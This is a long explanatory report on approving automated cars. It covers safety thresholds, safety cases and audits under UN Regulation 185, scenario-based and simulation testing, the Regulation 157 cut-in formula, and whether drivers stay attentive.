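The EU regulation also protects pedestrians through requirements for particular situations. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If the extra deaths happened in such crossings, the car would fail however many passengers it saved. Under Article 39, if an exemption waives a rule that protects pedestrians, a benefit to passengers can't make up for the lost protection.

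In the second case, also using invented numbers, the average human driver causes 12 deaths per billion miles, sober and attentive drivers cause 6, and the automated car causes 9. The car fails the careful-driver standard. Whether it has a positive risk balance depends on whose driving it replaces. If it replaces a typical mix of drivers, it prevents three deaths per billion miles, and it would prevent more if it replaced drunk drivers. If its customers are mostly people who would have driven sober and carefully, it causes three more deaths per billion miles.

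An assessor who has only the average can't tell these situations apart. The EU's definition helps a little because it specifies a comparable service. For a robotaxi, the natural comparison is with taxi drivers, who are presumably sober more often than the general public. Article 39 doesn't resolve this unless the waived rule relates to the difference.

The third car is much safer than human drivers, even sober ones, but it sometimes fails to recognise a lorry lying on its side across the road. A careful driver would see the lorry and stop. Thousands of cars running the same software may all make this mistake, and will keep making it until the manufacturer fixes the software.

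This car also has a positive risk balance. On a strict reading, it fails the careful-driver standard, because a careful driver would not drive into a visible lorry, even one with a good record elsewhere. A manufacturer could reply that the standard concerns the car's overall level of safety. The UN and British texts give that reply some support because they use the phrase "level of safety". This ambiguity is one reason to settle the interpretation before seeing the results.

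US regulators can treat the fault as a defect even if the car is safer than others on average. In Europe, the manufacturer has to estimate the remaining risk in situations the specific requirements don't cover. Ciuffo and colleagues say an authority can use these estimates to find the riskiest situations and look for further measures there. They also warn that adding up the remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the dangerous cases tend to be rare and unusual. An exemption under Article 39 would catch the fault only if the waived rule was meant to prevent it.

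### Whether to wait for safer cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known argument for a modest threshold in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In nearly all the futures they modelled, allowing automated cars onto the roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

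About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If automated cars had driven a tenth of the miles with a death rate 10% below average, about 370 fewer people would have died. With a death rate 90% below average, about 3,300 fewer would have died. Introducing the first cars early would therefore save about 370 lives a year until the better cars arrive. It would save considerably more if experience on the road made the better cars arrive sooner, but it would lead to more deaths overall if a series of early crashes led the public to reject the technology.

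A 10% threshold also leaves little margin for error. Showing that a car has a 10% lower rate of fatal crashes takes an enormous number of miles of driving, so an assessor with early data could easily approve a car that is 10% more dangerous.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on the average at all. He argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a good average can hide negligent driving and a transfer of risk to pedestrians and other vulnerable people. With the law professor William Widen, he proposes that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. On this view, a manufacturer whose car runs a red light and kills someone should not escape liability by pointing to years of safe driving, just as a human driver can't.

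Kalra and Groves count lives across the whole population, while Koopman asks what each road user is entitled to. A regulator could accept much of both arguments by requiring a modest overall improvement in safety and also refusing cars with known negligent behaviour. The two arguments conflict when a fault takes a long time to fix and the car would save lives in the meantime. Few lives would be lost by waiting a month for the manufacturer to fix the misidentified lorry, but if the fix takes five years, the regulator has to choose between saving more lives overall and keeping a car with a known fault off the road.

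The public seems to want more than a modest improvement in safety. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 68% of American adults thought safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% thought they should be less strict. In its comments on the EU's draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for acceptance criteria that set a higher level of safety than the relevant service already achieves and that count serious injuries as well as deaths.

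When an earlier British government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not, some because they too wanted a higher one. The present government kept that standard as the minimum, arguing in *Automated vehicles* that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. RAND makes the same argument about delay, but Britain uses it to defend a much higher threshold than 10% better than average.

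The threshold can also change as the number of cars grows. A regulator can approve a thousand cars on a modest standard, then require stronger evidence before it allows a million. A small fleet saves few lives, but it does limited damage if the assessor has misjudged it, and it produces evidence about how the cars drive in practice. Ciuffo and colleagues say it may be good practice to raise the acceptance criteria over time. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, also calls for the rules to change as evidence accumulates.

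## Writing and auditing the safety case

Once a regulator has settled how safe a car must be, the manufacturer has to show that its car meets the standard. Besides reporting its test results, it has to explain why those tests are enough. A safety case sets out this explanation so that an outsider can check it. The British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed an approval process for low-speed automated vehicles in which the manufacturer would submit the explanation, which the firm calls the "safety argument", with the analyses, test results and vehicle descriptions that support it.

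### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "on dry motorways at up to 130 km/h, this system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver". The claim has to identify the software version and the operational design domain, since evidence about other software or other roads may not support it. The manufacturer then divides the claim into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough to settle with a test, a calculation or a record.

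An argument is the reason the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. Suppose a car has braked for every type of obstacle on a list. The list must be complete for this to show that the car brakes for obstacles in general, so the list's completeness becomes another sub-claim that needs its own evidence.

Manufacturers also rely on assumptions they can't prove, for example that owners will replace worn tyres. A good safety case states these assumptions. It also lists known gaps in the evidence, such as a shortage of night-time recordings of overturned lorries, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

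Engineers often draw the structure of a safety case as a tree, using goal structuring notation. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim even though the evidence for it is genuine.

### Stopping for a stationary vehicle at night

The hypothetical Level 3 system described earlier drives on dry motorways, by day and night, at up to 130 km/h, and the driver may be reading. One branch of its safety case must cover a vehicle like the Honda in San Antonio. The claim in that branch might be: "On an unlit motorway, the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle in its lane, without the driver's help." That claim needs at least seven sub-claims.

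| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer knows what kinds of stopped vehicle the car will meet | Crash records, driving logs, a structured hazard analysis | A crash with a kind missing from the list, such as a lorry on its side |
| The system detects the vehicle from 150 metres in darkness | Track tests and road recordings with unlit vehicles of many shapes and colours | The test vehicles had their rear lights on |
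| The system decides to brake, and does not dismiss the vehicle as a sign or bridge | Logs of its decisions, with rates of missed and false braking | A later update made it more reluctant to brake, to reduce false alarms |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² | Brake tests with a full load, worn tyres and a downhill slope | Testers used new tyres on a level track |
| No single fault prevents detection or braking | Tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose, plus failure-rate calculations | Both sensors share a power supply |
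| The car can always see far enough ahead to stop | Tests on bends, over crests and behind vehicles that change lanes late | The vehicle in front hides the obstacle until it is too close |
| The car does not need the driver | Tests in which the driver never responds | The test driver braked in some of the recorded successes |

The distance of 150 metres comes from the braking calculation. At 130 km/h, the car covers 36 metres every second, so it travels 18 metres if half a second passes between detection and full braking. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 130 metres at 5 m/s². It needs a total of 148 metres. At 4.5 m/s² it would need 163 metres, so it would hit the stopped vehicle even if the sensors met their specification. A reviewer who checks the sensor tests and the brake tests separately could miss this.

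Reliable detection is harder to prove. If the system detects an unlit vehicle in 300 tests out of 300, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than about 1% of such vehicles. But if the fleet meets 10,000 of them a year, a miss rate of 1% would mean 100 misses a year.

A manufacturer might add a second sensor to reduce the number of vehicles missed. If each sensor misses one vehicle in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000 encounters. But if something such as dirt thrown up by a lorry blinds both sensors in one encounter in 1,000, they will both miss the vehicle at least ten times as often as calculated. The safety case therefore needs evidence about what makes the sensors fail together.

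The sixth sub-claim may be false. In San Antonio, the Chevrolet in front of the Ford changed lanes just before reaching the Honda. If an automated car is following two seconds behind another vehicle, and that vehicle changes lanes 40 metres before an obstacle, the automated car first detects the obstacle at about 112 metres. Even braking at 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at nearly 50 km/h.

The manufacturer could fix this by increasing the following distance to about 2.4 seconds, which is just enough in this example, or by reducing the car's speed, but not by adding more test reports. It could also argue that a competent and careful driver would have crashed too, but then it would have to weaken its claim that the car stops.

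### What each standard contributes

Engineers can base these branches on existing standards. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software error. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. These ratings combine into a level from A to D, with D the most demanding.

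Suppose a fault disables automatic braking on the motorway, where the car spends much of its time and a crash could be fatal. If at least 99% of drivers could avoid a crash by braking themselves, the hazard gets level B. If the driver is allowed to look away, the manufacturer can't count on them to brake, and the same hazard gets level D. The target for dangerous random hardware failures then falls from one per ten million hours to one per hundred million. A manufacturer that reuses a component from a supervised system therefore can't assume the original safety analysis still applies.

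ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but only for faults. MISRA, a British group known for its software guidelines, published guidance on automotive safety arguments in 2019. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) explains that the earlier guidance was also limited to faults. The 2024 document looks at personal transport as a service, and covers manufacturing, operation, maintenance and decommissioning as well as design.

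A car can also hit the Honda while every part works as its designers intended. Radar picks up echoes from signs and bridges as well as stopped cars, so designers may filter out many stationary objects to prevent needless braking. The filter could discard the Honda. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, along with foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then redesign the system or narrow its domain. It also has to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, and argue that the remaining ones are rare enough.

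UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers whether the safety argument is complete. Philip Koopman, who objects to judging cars by their average safety, led the drafting. The standard lists many topics that a safety case should address, including pitfalls such as counting the same evidence twice. If a topic does not apply, the manufacturer has to explain why. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate, so a manufacturer could follow it carefully and still set its safety target too low.

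A newer international technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, brings much of this together as guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI, the British standards body, published an identical edition, *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), which it lists as current. The specification covers design, testing and activities after deployment, and an ISO draft included a description of the safety case. According to BSI, it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, which probably include most of the systems that regulators will see first.

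### What Regulation 185 requires

UN Regulation 185, due to take effect in January 2027, makes the safety case, previously good practice, a condition of approval. The manufacturer must describe the system and its safety concept (how the design keeps risks acceptable) and present claims, arguments and evidence. According to Sidley, the description of the operational design domain must cover geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. A June proposal for the parallel global technical regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the manufacturer to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using backup components or withdrawing some functions.

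According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's working party GRVA submitted a guidance document for both regulations in November 2026. It explains how to apply the requirements to particular vehicles and how to provide evidence for them. Drafting proposals from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show what the drafters expected a manufacturer to explain.

The European Commission proposed using four criteria to judge whether the evidence covers enough situations: the driving environment, the car's competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. It said none of these could document coverage alone. For the stopped vehicle, the assessor would look at the combination of the unlit motorway, the ability to brake for stationary objects, the late lane change ahead and the rules on following distance. A manufacturer might have tested each of these but never the combination that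 occurred in San Antonio.

The regulation also requires periodic internal and external audits of the safety management system. These audits examine the organisation that has to keep the car safe, whereas a safety case concerns a particular car. An auditor might pick a near miss from the test logs and trace who reported it, who analysed the cause, which software release fixed it, and who checked the fix. If the report reached an engineer and went no further, the auditor has reason to doubt the company's other assurances. Regulation 171, which covers supervised systems, also has an annex of special audit requirements.

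Under Regulation 185, the national approval authority reviews the safety case. Countries that adopt the global technical regulation may designate another assessor, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The authority can question whether the evidence is suitable, demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests, and run its own confirmatory tests. The Commission's proposed guidance would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the manufacturer's claims, and test inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or beyond it. Testing beyond the boundary is useful because a car that can't recognise heavy rain may keep driving in it.

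Guidance proposed by SAE International would require a root cause analysis of any crash the car has during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with those causes in the final version.

These powers are broad, but the instructions for using them are incomplete. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 without matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions without matching requirements. The Commission wanted to harmonise audits of safety management systems and let countries recognise one another's certificates. Until the rules are clearer, two competent authorities could examine the same case quite differently.

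The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, raised similar problems with the draft global regulation. The draft required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, what qualifications they needed, or who would be responsible if a problem emerged later. The Alliance also argued that no jurisdiction yet had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. The Alliance has an interest in lighter oversight and opposes approval before sale in the United States. Still, an authority with too few specialists may well check that documents exist without assessing whether their arguments are sound.

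### How an auditor attacks a case

Auditors can usefully start by looking for hazards the safety case omits, because the rest of the argument can look sound without them. An auditor can write a separate list of hazards before reading the manufacturer's, then compare the two. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a British guide for reviewers, refers to several structured methods for finding hazards. Fault tree analysis, for example, works backwards from a crash to the combinations of events that could cause it.

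Engineers can also use the test logs to estimate roughly how much is missing. Under the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical rule, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If engineers have recorded 1,000 dangerous encounters, including ten types that occurred only once, about 1% of future encounters will be of a type they have never seen. This works only if future driving resembles the driving in the logs.

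Next, the auditor can check where each piece of evidence came from. A result from last year's software supports this year's only if the manufacturer repeats the test or shows that the changes do not affect the result. Evidence from another country has the same weakness. Millions of miles driven in California may include few situations like those on German motorways, where a car can approach from behind at 200 km/h. Those miles might still support a claim about the reliability of the brakes, so the auditor has to check the evidence for each claim separately.

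Assumptions about the driver also need checking. An engineer who helped design a takeover request will probably respond to it faster than a customer who has only just noticed it. In proposed guidance, the Commission says that test users should represent the people reasonably expected to use the system, and should not be limited to engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants.

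Learned components are the hardest to examine. If a programmer writes a rule that the car must brake for any object in its lane, an auditor can read the rule and look for exceptions. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and reading them does not reveal whether it will brake for a dark lorry. Retraining to fix one mistake may change how the network behaves elsewhere, so old test results are difficult to reuse.

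According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems described limited visibility into their decisions, problems reproducing results, and difficulty finding the cause of a crash. Japan proposed a process for deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

The Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company develops its AI. Its proposal for an "AI management system", listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. It would not require special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update, which would suit companies that update their software often. But a company can follow a sensible process and still produce a model that misses dark lorries, so the auditor would also need test results for the model installed in the car. A manufacturer can strengthen the safety case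 by adding a separate, simpler system that brakes for any large object ahead, provided it shows that the two systems do not fail together.

### Waymo's published method and the Nimrod review

Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the robotaxi company's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Their top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. They divide hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed computer), its driving behaviour, or its operation (such as trouble with a passenger). They reassess safety as the software and the service change, and they review the credibility of the argument and the evidence.

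This structure is sensible and covers hazards that a test of driving skill would miss. But the paper describes a method and does not include the full evidence for a particular software release, so an outside reader can judge whether Waymo is asking good questions but not whether a given robotaxi passed.

An example from aviation shows more clearly what outsiders can find when they see the whole file. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ,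 the independent adviser, for failing to do its job properly.

The Nimrod safety case had the right headings and an independent adviser, but it failed to prevent a disaster that careful analysis could have averted. Car assessors should therefore be wary of a manufacturer that treats years of successful driving as a reason to leave awkward hazards unresolved.

### Whether a manufacturer can judge itself

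Critics can fairly object that safety cases are self-serving, because the manufacturer writes the claims, selects the evidence and often pays the reviewer. The public usually can't check the finished case. For example, the file behind the Dutch approval of Tesla's system is confidential.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the manufacturer knows the system best and should have to prove that it is safe. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, set up after the Nimrod review, kept safety cases. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* argues that they make operators responsible for finding and controlling their own risks, because operators understand the system. A manufacturer could pass every test on a fixed list and still ignore a danger that the regulator had not anticipated. After a crash, an investigator can also hold the company to its written argument.

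This is a good argument for making the manufacturer write the case, but not for letting it choose a friendly reviewer. The solution is an authority with the expertise to reject a case and enough access to raw data to find evidence the manufacturer left out.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case reveals confidential design choices, testing methods and supplier details. It also worries that an assessor might judge one company using information learned from a competitor, and that American litigants could use a company's internal safety analyses against it. These concerns are reasonable, but fear of litigation could discourage a company from recording the doubts that a reviewer most needs to see.

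The Alliance itself suggests publishing redacted versions of safety cases where appropriate. A manufacturer could disclose its main claims, its assumptions about drivers and the known gaps without releasing its source code or naming its suppliers. Outside engineers could then at least point out a hazard that the safety case had missed.

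## Testing in simulation, on the track and on the road

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. A manufacturer can't test its car in every situation, so engineers choose types of situation, called scenarios, such as a slower car moving into the lane ahead. They test many versions of each scenario and argue that the results hold for the versions they did not test.

### From the operational design domain to a list of tests

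The work starts with the operational design domain. For the hypothetical motorway system, engineers would list the road layouts, speeds, lighting and kinds of vehicle that the car will meet on dry motorways by day and night. They would then look for scenarios that fit these conditions.

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish scenarios based on expert knowledge from those based on data, meaning crash records and recordings of everyday traffic. Crash records leave out near misses, while traffic recordings show how often ordinary situations occur but contain few crashes. Experts can propose a danger that nobody has recorded, but they can only guess how often it happens.

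Most scenario databases cover only one country or region. The EU-funded SUNRISE project developed a way to search several databases at once, and its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the search results cover a given domain.

Next, engineers describe each scenario with parameters and give each parameter a range. For a car cutting in, the parameters might include both cars' speeds, the gap between them, how fast the other car moves sideways and the grip of the road. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 versions of the scenario. Ten parameters give ten billion, so engineers have to choose a sample.

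Test scenarios drawn at random to match real traffic are mostly easy. A regular grid spreads the tests evenly across the range of conditions. A search algorithm uses earlier results to find failures faster, but it doesn't show how common they are. A 1% failure rate is therefore alarming in a sample that matches real traffic, but may be excellent in tests that an algorithm selected to produce failures.

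After running the tests, the manufacturer must judge their coverage, meaning how completely they represent the domain. UN Regulation 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires the manufacturer to cover normal, critical and failure situations and to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its coverage. The assessor then checks whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough. Road testing is one of these three methods, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

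The manufacturer chooses how to measure coverage, so a high score can mean little. If it divides speeds up to 130 km/h into two bands, one test in each gives 100% coverage, but the same two tests give only 15% if it uses 13 bands. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on how to select scenarios, encourages manufacturers to justify the number they chose, but it no longer refers to statistical methods for setting sample sizes. An assessor would still do well to ask for a statistical justification.

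There is also less published guidance on city driving. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* provides a framework for scenario-based evaluation, but it covers only limited-access highways and leaves out misuse and how the car communicates with its user.

### The cut-in test in Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers eyes-off lane keeping on motorways, contains one of the few scenarios with an exact pass mark. Another car, travelling more slowly at a constant speed, moves into the automated car's lane. The automated car must avoid a collision if

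time to collision > relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The regulation uses its value when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The requirement applies only if that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other car 60 km/h. The relative speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s:

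- Braking takes up 11.1 / 12 = 0.93 seconds of the time to collision.
- Adding the delay of 0.35 seconds gives 1.28 seconds.
- At 11.1 m/s, that is a gap of 14.2 metres.

If the gap is 15 metres, the automated car must avoid the collision. At a relative speed of 80 km/h, the threshold rises to about 49 metres.

If the gap is only 12 metres, the formula does not require the car to avoid the collision. A car that responded exactly as the formula assumes would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 18 km/h. But one that braked at 8 m/s², which good tyres can manage on a dry road, would just miss it, so the pass mark is some way below what is physically possible.

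The regulation also gives two models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. In the simpler one, the driver notices another car cutting in when that car has moved 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

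Suppose the other car is 1.9 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The model driver starts braking 0.43 seconds after the point where the gap is measured under the regulation, and needs a gap of about 16 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is 15 metres, the automated car therefore has to do better than the model driver.

If the other car drifts across at 0.5 m/s instead, the model driver has more warning and avoids the collision even from 12 metres. The formula doesn't require the automated car to do the same. However, the regulation separately forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and this one is preventable according to the regulation's own model. An assessor who checked only the formula would miss it. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that showing compliance with a general requirement like this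 takes an argument with quantified evidence, whereas a specific requirement can have a pass or fail for each test. Both models can only brake, although a careful person might sometimes steer to avoid a collision.

### What each setting can show

A manufacturer can run the same cut-in in several settings.

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds to thousands of versions, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether the real sensors, computer and brakes behave like the models |
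| Real car with simulated surroundings | Real steering, braking and delays, with nobody in danger | How the real sensors cope with glare, dirt or reflections, if their input is simulated |
| Test track | How the complete car handles a chosen situation, several times over | Most of the possible versions, or the behaviour of real traffic |
| Public road | How the car copes with real traffic and with situations nobody planned | Dangerous situations on demand, or exact repeats |

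A sensible programme combines simulation, track tests and road driving. Engineers might simulate 100,000 cut-ins, then stage 50 on a track, including those the car came closest to failing in simulation. Road driving can then show whether people cut in at the speeds and distances the engineers assumed.

### How a simulator earns trust

Regulators already accept some simulated evidence. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), three UN regulations, including those for hands-off and eyes-off driving, allow virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical ones. Regulation 185 makes the simulator's credibility part of the approval.

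*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of rFpro, a company that sells simulators, summarises the draft of the parallel global regulation. Under the draft, manufacturers must describe the scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty of their simulation tools. They must also document estimates of numerical error and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft does not prescribe a level of realism, but the quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk.

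In the cut-in with a gap of 15 metres, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds has 0.8 metres to spare. If the real car takes 0.1 seconds longer to respond than the simulated one, it travels another 1.1 metres towards the other car and hits it at about 7 km/h. A simulator with an error of 0.1 seconds can therefore produce the wrong result for this test, but could be accurate enough for a gap of 30 metres.

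Such delays are a realistic worry. One participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, noted that a model may behave differently once engineers have converted it to run on the car's more limited computer. The manufacturer needs to measure the delay in the car and put it into the simulator. It then needs to check the result against track tests that it did not use to adjust the simulator, because a match with the tests it did use would show only that the adjustment worked.

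The manufacturer also has to keep track of simulation versions. If engineers improve the tyre model after the track comparison, the old comparison may no longer apply. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to store every version of the simulation tools used to produce data for approval, so that an investigator can later rerun a test that was used as evidence of the car's safety.

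The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft global rules on simulation are too prescriptive, even covering staff qualifications, and that they give no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second complaint is stronger, because without a benchmark it is hard to say whether an error of 0.1 seconds is acceptable.

A simulator combines models of the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing credibility, including the European Commission's, and concludes that all of them suit individual models better than combinations of models. A camera model and a brake model might each be within tolerance, but if both slightly overestimate performance, their errors add up when the simulator tests how the car responds to another vehicle cutting in.

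### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports hundreds of matched tests on a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on two indoor tracks, one of them a 4-by-4-metre loop. The researchers used both modular and end-to-end driving software and tracked the car's position 100 times a second.

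They compared four settings:

- a fully simulated car and track
- the real car driving on simulated sensor data
- the real car with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data
- the real car with real obstacles

The full simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied. Using the real car with simulated sensor data made the steering and acceleration more realistic, but didn't fix the problems with the simulated data. Differences in what the car sensed mattered more than differences in how it moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to reality, and was the only one of the three substitutes for real-world testing that reproduced the real car's failures.

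This suggests that an assessor should spend more time on the simulated camera than on the simulated tyres. But the depth sensor had a range of 5 metres and the car drove indoors, so this might not hold for a full-size car on a wet motorway.

*Sim2Val* (2025) used a full-size car. Its researchers took events from road tests, such as junctions and bends, replayed the first two seconds of each in a simulator, and then let the software drive for eight seconds. Simulated measures, such as the distance to the nearest other road user, correlated strongly with the same measures from the road. Engineers can use this correlation to make more precise estimates from a limited number of road tests. Correlation alone doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator that overstated every gap by a metre would correlate perfectly with reality and still pass cars that crash.

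The wider literature is large but of limited use to assessors. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of the 235 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes together. A study can therefore show that simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the car now passes and fails the same tests in simulation and in reality.

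They also distinguish false confidence, when a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that would not happen on the road. One way to reduce false alarms is to run each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used three and treated a failure as valid only if it occurred in all of them. This rule saves engineers from investigating faults in the simulator, but it is risky for an assessor. If only one simulator models headlight glare properly, a real failure caused by glare will appear only in that simulator, and the rule will reject it.

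### How a car can pass its tests and still be dangerous

Even with a perfect simulator, developers can tune a car to scenarios they know. Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles have much the same pedestrian test, in which the pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h. A car could pass every version of this test and still hit a jogger crossing at 10 km/h. This can happen without any cheating, because developers are supposed to fix the failures they know about. A manufacturer can guard against it by keeping some test scenarios hidden from its developers.

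Rare combinations of conditions are harder to deal with. Suppose spray, a tight bend, an unlit vehicle and a late lane change ahead each occur independently in one encounter in 20. All four would then occur together once in 160,000 encounters on average. A database of 100,000 encounters would contain about 5,000 examples of each condition, but more likely than not no example of all four together.

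Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) that the EU has accepted this uncertainty and moved part of the testing onto public roads. In his view, the rules for fully automated vehicles leave the risks unresolved at approval and make the public subjects of a continuing experiment. This description is fair, though no finite set of tests could remove the uncertainty before approval.

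Pass rates can also mislead, because they leave out how often each scenario occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the likelihood and severity of a crash in it, then adding up the results. Suppose another vehicle cuts in closely once every 1,000 hours, and the car crashes in one of every 1,000 cut-ins. Suppose it also meets an overturned lorry once every million hours and crashes half the time. The pass rate is 99.9% for cut-ins and 50% for lorries, but cut-ins cause twice as many crashes, at one per million hours.

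The lorry might still deserve attention first if hitting it is far more likely to kill someone. An assessor can't compare the two risks from a list of passes and failures. If the cut-in causes a failure about once in 1,000 runs, a manufacturer that ran it 1,000 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

### What the authority's own tests add

Under Regulation 185, the authority can run its own tests to check the manufacturer's evidence, much as RDW did with Tesla's supervised system. In April 2026, SAE International proposed that assessors should also be able to identify scenarios missing from the evidence and ask the manufacturer to test them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor could vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions and compare the new results with the original ones.

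These variations are a good way to catch a car that has been tuned to the published tests. If a car passes those tests but fails 20% of slightly different ones, 20 randomly chosen variations have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. They are much less useful for finding rare faults. If the car fails 1% of the time, 20 tests have only an 18% chance of exposing a failure. Twenty passes therefore give an authority good reason to believe that the manufacturer's results are not wildly wrong, but little evidence that the car is safe enough.

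This works only if the manufacturer can't predict which tests will be chosen. If it knows the exact speeds and distances a month in advance, it can tune the car to those too.

The authority also has to decide where to test. The European Commission's proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows confirmatory tests in simulation, provided they stay within what the simulator can do. If the authority uses the manufacturer's own simulator, it can check whether the manufacturer reported its results accurately, but any error in the simulator will affect the authority's results too. To find such an error, the authority has to test the car on a track.

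## Showing that drivers stay attentive or can take over in time

A car can pass every simulation and track test and still depend on a human for its safety. The manufacturer then has to show that drivers will do what the system requires of them, just as it has to show that the brakes will work. Drivers who supervise the car have to notice hazards without being prompted, while those allowed to take their eyes off the road have to respond to a takeover request.

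The claim that drivers stay attentive and the claim that they can take over in time need separate evidence. A person who puts down a book and takes the wheel within three seconds of an alarm could be a good fallback at Level 3, but the same person might let a Level 2 car drive into a stopped lorry, because a system that hasn't recognised the lorry won't sound an alarm.

### Why supervising drivers stop watching

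Suppose a supervised system fails to respond to a stopped vehicle once every 100,000 km, and its driver misses one in 100 of these failures, so the car crashes once every 10 million km. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails only once every million km. If the driver gets used to a system that almost never fails and starts missing one failure in ten, the car still crashes once every 10 million km.

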